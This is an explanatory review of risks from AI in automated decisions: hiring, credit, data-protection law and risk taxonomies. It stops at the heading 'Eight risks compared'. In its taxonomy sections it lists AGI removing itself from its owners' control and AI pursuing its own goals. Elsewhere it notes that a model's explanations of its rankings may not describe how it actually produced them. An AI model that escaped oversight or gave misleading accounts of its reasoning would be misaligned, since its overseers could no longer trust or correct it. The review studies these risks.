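# Risks of Advanced AI in Automated Decision-Making: What Reviews and Taxonomies Find

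## What is an automated decision, and what do capable AI systems change?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions that people would otherwise make. Lenders use it to accept or refuse applicants, employers to shortlist candidates, insurers to set prices and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. Lenders were already scoring borrowers with simple statistical formulas decades ago, but today's systems are far more capable. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can read a CV or a medical note, and AI agents can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Research on the risks developed in two largely separate literatures, one about scoring systems built for a single purpose and one about advanced AI in general. A finding about credit scores may not hold for an agent, so it matters which kind of system a study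 examined.

For the purpose of studying risk, an automated decision is a decision about a person, organisation or action that a computer system makes or largely determines. In decision support, a system advises a person who formally makes the decision. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide to corporate governance, describes the usual design through the example of a bank loan. Developers run a machine learning algorithm on the records of past customers to find patterns of transactions that go with repayment. The resulting model takes a new applicant's transactions and returns a probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank lends to people above a cut-off. Managers choose the goal and developers choose the data, but nobody writes the rule that separates one applicant from another.

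Organisations automate for good reasons. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, credits automated recruitment tools with handling large numbers of applications quickly and consistently. Cheaper processing can also mean that someone considers an application that would otherwise have gone unread. Automated systems should be compared with the people they would replace, and human decision-makers are a weak standard. Caetano and colleagues point to research on human bias and on noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, and add that an organisation that never measures its human decisions may not know how bad they are. The drawback of consistency is that a mistake in a shared system affects every applicant to whom it applies, rather than only the applications one recruiter handles.

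### Where advice becomes a decision

European data protection law distinguishes automated decisions from decision support, but the difference is largely a matter of degree. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome.

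The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that most lawyers call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay, on the assumption that people with similar characteristics behave alike, and sends the score to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what information the agency held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

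The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that a bank which receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". It also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing, or get one from the bank, which generally does not know how the agency produced the score. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the press release issued with the judgment, explains that the prohibition applies where clients give the score a "determining role", and that the German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

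A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score almost determines the outcome there. If another bank reads the rest of the file and refuses 55, the score looks much more like advice, even though the agency calculated it the same way for both. The Court did not set a percentage at which advice becomes a decision.

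A decision can still count as automated when a human reviews it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now applies this test by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator proposes that the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs and limitations, and that designing the system should not count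 as involvement because it comes before any real case.

The UK and the EU are both moving towards allowing more automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its general prohibition on solely automated decisions with a framework that allows them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In the EU, a reform package called the Digital Omnibus would make it easier to argue that a contract requires automation. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a draft from April, keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but adds that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have taken the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the European Parliament was still discussing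 the package in mid-November.

### How common such decisions are

Recruitment offers the best recent evidence. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers described their hiring processes to the ICO, which concluded that many of those using automation were probably making solely automated decisions with significant effects on candidates. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. National Technology's *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that employers most often automate the early filtering of candidates, which probably explains this belief. A manager who interviews ten people and picks one has made a human decision about those ten, but nobody made one about the hundreds whom the filter removed.

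The German court found that a poor score nearly always ended an application for consumer credit at the banks in question. Platform companies such as Uber use automated fraud detection when deciding who may keep working. Canadian immigration authorities have automated parts of their work since 2014.

None of this yields a reliable percentage. The employers who spoke to the ICO were volunteers, and the regulator did not audit them, so their practices may differ from those of employers who did not take part. The ICO's main finding also covers automated tools of every kind, so it does not show how many employers have moved from older screening software to language models. Figures for general AI use are much larger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, which shows how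 easily a manager can access such a system but not how many managers let it choose whom to hire.

### One job application, four systems

Suppose a hospital group advertises for a pharmacy technician and receives 400 applications. One is from a woman with three years' experience and a certificate from abroad.

With a fixed scoring formula, the hospital awards four points for each year of pharmacy work, up to five years, and ten points for a domestic certificate. Everyone with at least 20 points gets an interview. The applicant scores 12, so the hospital rejects her. The hospital has delegated only the arithmetic and the discretion a clerk might have used in an unusual case. Anyone can repeat the sum. The applicant can argue that her certificate is equivalent to a domestic one, and anyone can see that accepting this argument would raise her score to 22 and get her an interview.

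A trained predictor uses the same form but derives its own weights, in this case from the records of former employees, to estimate the chance that a new recruit will leave within two years. It returns 0.59 for this applicant, above the hospital's limit of 0.5. The hospital has now delegated the rule itself. Staff can still check whether her data are correct, whether early departure is a sensible thing to predict, and how often the model produces a false positive, meaning that it flags someone who would have stayed. They may not be able to find out why she scored 0.59, a problem called opacity. Caetano and colleagues warn that managers and auditors may be unable to read machine-generated rules, and that the system may keep no record of the reasons for its decisions.

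If the hospital uses a language model, it no longer needs the form. A recruiter uploads 400 CVs and asks the model in ordinary English to rank them by suitability for the post. The hospital delegates the interpretation of the evidence to the model, including what "suitability" means and whether a foreign certificate satisfies it. The recruiter can read any CV and compare it with its rank, or submit the same CV under two names to see whether the rank changes. The model will also explain its ranking on request, but a plausible explanation may not describe how the model actually produced the ranking. The recruiter probably reads only the top 20 CVs. In that case, no one reads the CV of the applicant in 60th place, even though a person makes the final appointment.

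An AI agent can take over the rest of the process. It searches professional networks for candidates, writes to them, interviews them by text or voice, scores their answers and sends the rejections. The hospital has delegated the choice of what information to gather and the power to act on it. Managers can limit the agent's permissions, require approval before any rejection goes out, and read logs and transcripts afterwards. But the agent has produced much of the evidence in those logs. Reviewers cannot tell from this applicant's transcript alone whether the agent asked her harder questions than it asked others, and they have no application to review from a candidate its search never found.

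### What greater capability changes

Formulas and conventional predictors need fixed fields, so someone has to decide in advance which facts count. A language model can work directly from a CV, a reference letter or an interview recording. This could help the pharmacy applicant, whose certificate had no box on the form, but it also means the decision can depend on features nobody meant to consider, such as how fluently she writes. Caetano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that machines perform well only in narrow domains and that automation removes all discretion from dealings with customers. Neither statement describes current systems. Their concern that managers don't state objectives precisely enough still applies, but the result is different. Vague objectives once tended to produce systems that visibly failed, whereas a language model will fill in the missing criteria and return a tidy ranking.

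A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can also do many kinds of task and was not built for any one decision. The hospital might use the same model to write the advertisement, rank the CVs and draft the rejections, without anyone having tested it for hiring. Good results on other tasks are a poor substitute for such a test because capabilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

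The tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By November, the evaluation group METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The two measures differ and neither concerns hiring, but both imply that a system can take more steps before a person looks at the result. The chance of at least one error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

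Cost may matter as much as any of this. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each of 400 CVs needs about 33 hours, and the price of that time limits how many decisions an organisation makes. A model removes most of that limit, so the hospital can screen everyone, or screen its existing staff every month, which it would never have paid people to do. Verifying the ranking by reading all 400 CVs would still take a person 33 hours and cancel the saving, so the hospital is under constant pressure to check only a sample. Reviewers who do check may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it failed to flag.

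### Terms for risk, and for the literature about it

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a ranking model that misreads foreign certificates. Harm is damage that has happened to people, institutions or the environment, such as when a qualified technician misses out on a job she would otherwise have got. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Many harms are never recorded as incidents. A rejected applicant, for example, seldom learns whether an AI system was involved in the decision.

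Risk is the possibility of harm, judged by its likelihood and severity where anyone can estimate them. Caetano and colleagues treat "high risk" as a statement about expected loss, which in the simplest case is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 2% of 10,000 qualified applicants, and human recruiters would wrongly reject 4%. If each wrongful rejection is equally serious, the tool does less expected harm, with 200 rejections against 400. That conclusion could change if the tool rejected the same 200 people at every employer, or if they could not appeal. Estimates of this kind are rare. Caetano and colleagues declined to rank the risks they listed because a risk can be irrelevant in one setting and critical in another. They also warned that organisations with room for discretion have incentives to underestimate risks.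 Legislators who list "high-risk" decisions still have to make such judgements.

Much of what researchers know about these risks comes from works that collect and sort other research. A systematic review is a literature review that reports its search method, its rules for including studies, and how many studies it kept and dropped, so that others can repeat or criticise the selection. A meta-review reviews other reviews or classifications. It covers more ground, but it inherits their omissions and may count one original study several times if several reviews cite it. A risk taxonomy sorts risks into a structured set of categories, for example by cause, by the kind of harm or by who suffers it. How a case is classified depends on the categories chosen. The pharmacy applicant's rejection could go under discrimination, unreliable software or weak human oversight, and two careful taxonomies might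 classify it differently.

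## How do the broad reviews of AI risk sort what they find?

The broadest reviews of AI risk sort it differently, partly because their authors asked different questions. One team collected every general classification of AI risks it could find. Two others searched academic databases, one for risks from machines at least as intelligent as people and the other for risks to whole societies. A fourth group, writing for governments, relied on expert judgement. None of the four set out to study automated decisions. Lending, hiring and medical decisions appear in their work, but in categories they built for other purposes.

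### A catalogue of other people's lists

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the largest of these projects, a public database called the AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) present it as a way to reduce confusion over terms. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model should not leak its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance. Their article is a meta-review of risk classifications rather than of studies of harm, so an entry in the database shows that someone thought a risk worth listing, but not necessarily that anyone has measured it.

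In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language work that mentioned AI, a word for risk or harm, and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". Citation searches and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the most promising records first. They stopped after a long run of irrelevant records, having screened 7,945 and left 9,343 unread. This method saves a lot of work but depends on a good ranking. One of four papers the team already knew to be essential was several thousand places down the first queue, and the reviewers reached it only after switching to a different ranking model.

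They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks that applied across several sectors and places. By December 2025 people had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. Only 21 of the 74 came from the database search, while 13 came from citations and 40 from recommendations.

The team copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping each author's wording. The figure counts entries, so the same danger can appear more than once. If ten frameworks list biased hiring, the database has ten entries for it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework for auditing AI systems, notes that equivalent concepts from different sources remain separate, and accepts this duplication for the sake of comprehensiveness. The kind of AI an entry concerns is also often unclear. Of the 74 documents,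 27 never define the kind of AI they cover, 13 concern large language models, and only three are explicitly about machine learning, the broader family of methods behind the loan-scoring model described earlier.

### How 1,725 entries became 24 subdomains

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They chose a published classification, tried to place a sample of risks in it, and looked for common themes among those that did not fit. They then added or changed categories, coded more entries, and repeated the process until the categories covered all the relevant risks. This is quicker than building a classification from scratch, but they acknowledge that the starting framework influences how they interpret the material and may fit some of it badly. They did this twice, because some authors classify risks by how they arise and others by the damage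 they do.

The causal taxonomy deals with how risks arise, and grew out of a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the ways AI could become dangerous. It has three variables:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, the point at which end users start to use the system.

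Each variable also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. For example, cloning someone's voice to commit fraud is a human, intentional, post-deployment risk. A chatbot accidentally giving a patient dangerous advice is an AI, unintentional, post-deployment risk.

The coders attributed 42% of the risks to AI and 38% to humans. They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These are shares of the risks that authors chose to list, so they don't measure how much harm AI systems cause. They also depend on which documents the team has collected. *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, ITPro's news report on the original release, gives 51% for AI and 34% for humans. The difference shrank from 17 percentage points to four as the collection grew from 43 documents in August 2024 to 74 in December 2025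 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

The division between human and AI causes suits automated decisions poorly because, in decision support, the system and the person can both contribute to a mistake. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from such interactions and that their taxonomy simplifies them. The coders also followed each author's wording, so they would record an AI cause if a sentence described a model that discriminates and a human cause if it described developers who chose poor training data, even if both sentences were about the same system.

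The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. The team started from a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that sorted risks from language models into six areas. Many entries about technical failures, security attacks and competition between developers did not fit, so the team revised the scheme until it had seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
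| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
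| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and poorer jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

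The domains still reflect their origin in language models. Refusing someone a mortgage and generating hate speech belong to the same domain, and no domain is specifically for decisions. A reader interested in automated decisions has to look under discrimination, overreliance, robustness and transparency, which fall in three different domains. Although the domains overlap, the coders assigned each entry only to its most relevant subdomain. Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the list, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

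### Searching for one kind of risk

In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) reviewed peer-reviewed journal articles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as non-human agents with human-level intelligence or above. On 26 August 2020 they searched three databases for the term and near-synonyms such as "strong AI", combined with words for danger and safety. The search returned 136 records, or 97 without duplicates, and 11 articles met their criteria. They found five more in the bibliographies of those articles, for a total of 16. They excluded conference papers, preprints and books, although they acknowledged that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences.

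They sorted the risks into six categories:

- AGI that removes itself from the control of its owners or managers
- AGI with unsafe goals, whether people set them or the system develops them
- the development of unsafe AGI, particularly in a race to be first
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI by existing laws and risk procedures
- existential risks, meaning threats to humanity as a whole

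The evidence for these categories is mostly argument. Eight of the 16 articles are philosophical discussions. The others include several modelling exercises, two assessments of existing rules and a survey of public perceptions. No AGI existed to observe. Only three articles specify what the system does. One covers 12 occupations, driverless vehicles and smart homes, another a malicious AGI, and the third AGI in manufacturing, communication and technology. McLean and colleagues consider this a significant weakness, because most formal methods of risk assessment need a description of the task and the goal. Without that description, nobody can compare the system with the loan officer or doctor it would replace. None of the articles concerned healthcare, where, the reviewers point out, an AGI might make life-or-death decisions.

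The review is now best read as a record of what scholars worried about before general-purpose models came into everyday use, because its search is more than six years old. The closest successor is *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a narrative review of the tacit assumptions behind arguments about existential risk. It updates that debate but, unlike the earlier review, does not search systematically for every sort of AGI risk.

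Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues searched a larger literature for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They used the EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could spread widely, and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In May 2024 they tested searches for set phrases, such as "systemic risk" and "societal harm", against searches where the words could appear separately. They chose the set phrases because about a quarter of those results were relevant, compared with 13% for the separate words.

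That search found 1,781 documents in three databases, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86. The team accepted English-language reports, books, dissertations and working papers as well as journal articles. Because the search relied on expressions like "societal harm", it would have missed a study of wrongful automated credit refusals that used none of them.

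Uuk and colleagues found 13 categories of systemic risk in the 86 documents: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They did not rank the categories, so the list is alphabetical. They also listed 50 sources of risk, meaning factors that cause or contribute to harm. Several apply directly to automated decisions, including biased training data, opaque networks, automation bias, limited human oversight and "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few models. The researchers based both lists on a rapid reading of the documents, and fuller coding was still under way. They describe how academics write about these risks and take no position on whether the risks are plausible.

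### Expert judgement instead of a search

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues is an expert synthesis written by a team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a later draft went to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had the final say over the content.

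Bengio and colleagues describe a drafting and review process rather than the search and selection rules of a systematic review, so it is harder to tell why they discuss one study and omit another. But they weigh the evidence, which Slattery and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues do not attempt. For example, they report robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while their evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Counting how often authors mention each risk would not show this difference.

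In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues divide eight risks into three groups. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are either failures of reliability or loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" differently from the EU AI Act, to mean risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A major cyberattack could therefore be a systemic risk for Uuk and colleagues, but it counts as malicious use in the Safety Report.

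The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI and left out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. They intend the report to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. Readers comparing the two editions could easily mistake the narrower scope for a finding that bias had become less of a problem.

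The four reviews are not independent, so a risk that all four mention has weaker support than four separate findings would give it. Peter Slattery, Risto Uuk and Carina Prunkl co-wrote the taxonomy of systemic risks. Slattery and Uuk also co-wrote the MIT article, and Prunkl is a lead writer of the Safety Report. The 74 documents in the MIT collection include the McLean review, a version of the Uuk taxonomy and the 2025 Safety Report.

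### One wrongful loan refusal, coded four ways

Suppose a bank refuses a €9,000 loan to a self-employed cleaner who moved to the country two years ago and would have repaid it. The bank trained its model mostly on people with long local credit histories, and the model overestimates her chance of defaulting. A loan officer could overrule the model but accepts its recommendation after glancing at her file. Nobody at the bank can tell her which facts counted against her.

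The case fits easily into the MIT domain taxonomy, because Slattery and colleagues give the wrongful rejection of loan applications as an example of unfair discrimination. Their coders attributed 71% of the risks in that subdomain to AI, classed 78% as unintentional and placed 61% after deployment, so the usual code for such a refusal would be AI, unintentional, post-deployment. Other codes would be just as defensible. If an author stressed the choice of training data, the coders would class the risk as human and pre-deployment. The officer's quick glance could go under overreliance, and the missing explanation under lack of transparency. If the model had misread her income for reasons unrelated to her background, the refusal would belong under lack of robustness.

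The scheme separates these failures well, but it does not record their sequence, in which unrepresentative data led to a wrong score and an inattentive officer let it through. The code would also be the same whether the bank had refused one such applicant or 10,000. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture interactions between risks, or their likelihood and severity.

Uuk and colleagues would not count a single loan refusal as a systemic risk because it is too small, and they would exclude a scoring model built only for lending because it is not general-purpose. A bank could wrongly refuse several hundred people a year without creating a systemic risk in their sense. The case would qualify if a general-purpose model treated very large numbers of people this way, and it might then go under discrimination, economy or fundamental rights. Their list of sources fits the refusal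 better than their categories do. Biased training data, opacity, automation bias and unclear responsibility all apply, and an analyst can record them together. If most banks used the same model, algorithmic monoculture would also apply.

McLean and colleagues would exclude the case, since a credit model is far from being an AGI. If an AGI did run the bank's lending, the closest category would be unsafe goals. A system told only to minimise defaults can succeed by refusing anyone unusual, and so can a much simpler model or a human manager whose bonus depends on the default rate. The category is useful for questioning what the bank asked the system to achieve, but not for finding the gap in the data or the officer's inattention.

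Single-purpose scoring models are outside the Safety Report's scope. If the bank had used a language model to assess the application, the refusal would fall into two of the report's three groups. The mistaken estimate would be a reliability problem, which counts as a malfunction. The officer's deference would be automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues discuss under human autonomy, a systemic risk. There would be no separate category for the fact that such errors fall mainly on recent migrants, which could have gone under bias in the 2025 edition.

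Because of these differences, anyone who counts cases by searching for one kind of problem would miss those described as another. For example, a search for "discrimination" would miss refusals that an author had described as technical errors.

### What the reviews leave out

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge limits in their coding. One person coded each risk and took difficult cases to the team, and nobody outside the team has tested whether independent users would sort the risks the same way. In a trial of which documents to include, two of the researchers agreed on 21 of 23 records, but choosing a document is simpler than deciding whether a bad loan decision is discrimination or a lack of robustness. Disagreements about coding would affect small categories most. Unequal performance across groups accounts for only about 1% of the entries, so reclassifying a dozen borderline cases could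 nearly double its share or almost empty the category.

All three systematic searches were limited to English. Slattery and colleagues say they lacked the resources to retrieve and translate other material. Research in Dutch, Spanish or Chinese on automated welfare or credit decisions could be included only if an English version existed. The reviews have also aged quickly, since their most recent evidence is from the end of 2025, before agents could complete software tasks lasting a day or more.

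The most serious omission for the study of automated decisions is sector-specific work. Slattery and colleagues excluded classifications of a single industry or place, and they advise readers with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnostics, to consult specialised taxonomies. They also excluded documents about a single category of risk, giving as an example "content solely focused on different types of unfair decision-making". They added this second rule after registering their protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents.

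Both rules make sense for a general catalogue, which dozens of medical or financial taxonomies could otherwise dominate. But they exclude much of the work by people who study credit, welfare and medicine most closely. The collection includes one document about credit, a 2023 report by the AI Verify Foundation on a model that classifies credit risk. It was one of only two documents from which the team could extract no distinct risks.

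Specialists can notice problems that a general list is likely to leave out. In lending, for instance, a bank learns that it accepted a bad borrower when the borrower stops paying, but it seldom learns that it refused a good one, because an applicant who never receives a loan cannot repay it. The bank's own records will therefore make its model look better than it is. The label "Lack of capability or robustness" covers this problem in principle, but readers would not learn about the problem from it.

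Other general reviews have made similar choices. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a review of measures for reducing AI risks, leaves out particular sectors and documents in other languages. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes the growing number of sector-specific taxonomies but focuses on generic ones.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, makes the related criticism that the MIT database concentrates on model developers and often overlooks what smaller deployers and third-party users need to reduce risks. Most organisations that automate decisions are deployers. A small lender that buys a model usually cannot retrain it, but it can change the approval cut-off, give its loan officers time to read the files and let applicants appeal.

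## Which risks of automated decisions recur across the literature?

Unequal treatment and loss of privacy appear most often in published classifications of AI risk. Opacity and unclear accountability seldom have their own category, although both affect whether a person can challenge a decision. Loss of control appears only in the broad reviews, which also cover more advanced AI. Comparing the classifications takes care because researchers who study harm classify the damage people suffer, while legislators classify the decisions.

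### Schemes built around harm

The classifications that deal most directly with automated decisions start with harms to people. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, published one in 2017 and has since updated it. For *Potential Harms And Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*, FPF staff reviewed books and articles on algorithmic discrimination and AI risk management. They distilled these into three tables, which cover the harms of automated decision-making, the risks that generative AI heightens, and ways to reduce both. A language model that ranks CVs illustrates the heightened risk, since it can keep someone from getting a job just as an older scoring system could, but in more settings.

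Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, asked how computing researchers describe harm. They found 85 articles in a database search, added 125 sources from citations and from the publications of campaign groups and professional bodies, and excluded 38, which left 172. They sorted the harms into five kinds:

- Allocative harm: a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a marginalised group, for example by refusing its members mortgages or jobs.
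- Quality-of-service harm: a system works less well for some groups than for others.
- Representational harm: a system reinforces beliefs that place some social groups below others, such as stereotypes.
- Interpersonal harm: a technology damages relations between people or communities.
- Social system harm: a system increases inequality or destabilises society.

Suppose a hospital's AI interviewer keeps mishearing a pharmacy applicant with a foreign accent. Having to repeat every answer is a quality-of-service harm, even if she gets the job. If the hospital rejects her because of it, she also suffers an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues recorded more than one kind of harm in about 80% of their sources. But their definitions depend heavily on group membership, so a tool that wrongly rejected applicants at random would do a lot of damage that doesn't fit any of the five kinds well.

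*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These divide into 69 more specific harms. The taxonomy draws on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The repository held more than 1,500 cases at the time, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* reports that it now holds more than 2,200.

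An annotator can attach several harms to one incident, marking each as actual or potential. The entry for the cleaner whose bank wrongly refused her a loan would list an actual financial harm, probably a human rights harm because the error affected recent migrants, and perhaps a potential psychological harm. Abercrombie and colleagues left out causes so that members of the public could use the scheme without technical knowledge. The cleaner's entry would therefore look the same whether the fault lay in the training data, the model or the loan officer's cursory check.

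*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies of large language models, selected from about 2,000 records, and arranges the harms by stage: training data, biased or unreliable output, deliberate misuse, wider social effects, and particular applications, including high-stakes decision-making. For example, a qualification that a model invents in a CV summary is unreliable output at first, and becomes a decision-making harm when a recruiter acts on it.

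Reviews of particular sectors can show where a problem comes from. Abercrombie and colleagues summarise an analysis by Burema and colleagues of 125 incidents in policing, education, politics, healthcare and the car industry. Some ethical problems appeared in several sectors, while others grew out of a sector's existing structures and activities. For company decisions, Caetano and colleagues look more closely at management problems, including vague objectives and missing records of reasons, which a bank's directors would not know to fix from a list of harms to applicants.

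### Which decisions legislators single out

*Annex III* of the EU AI Act lists eight areas where a bad decision could do serious damage and AI systems are normally high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Systems that only give advice can also be high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that recommends jobseekers for vacancies. It falls under employment and cannot use the Act's exceptions because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

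The EU's rules for these systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date. This amendment is separate from the proposed change to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

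Colorado has the broader of two US state schemes that take effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a "consequential decision" as one that affects a person's access to any of seven areas, or the terms of that access. The law covers systems that "materially influence" such a decision, meaning their output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Organisations must give notice that they use such a system, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

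California's rules are narrower than Colorado's law. They apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, and they exclude many smaller businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Suppose a large employer uses software to rank applicants, and a recruiter understands the ranking, reads the other evidence, and has authority to depart from the ranking. Colorado's law would probably apply, because the ranking affects who gets an interview, but California's rules would not.

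| Decision about | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renting or buying a home | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Life and health only | Yes | No |
| Healthcare | Access to public services; emergency triage | Yes | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policing, migration and courts | Yes | No | No |

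Both the EU and Colorado make exceptions for fraud detection, although a person wrongly flagged for fraud can lose a loan or a livelihood. The EU's exception is narrower because it applies only to the item on credit. When Uber closed drivers' accounts after its systems flagged fraud, the decisions would probably still have fallen under the EU's employment area, which includes ending "work-related contractual relationships". Colorado excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology more generally. Its employment area also covers only relationships between employers and employees, so drivers who work as contractors might have no protection there even without the fraud exclusion.

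These lists reflect political judgements about what is at stake, and they change with politics. Colorado's law replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the earlier act required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas its replacement deals mainly with notice. In late October 2026 the rules for applying the new law were still an interim draft. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The state had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

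### Eight risks compared

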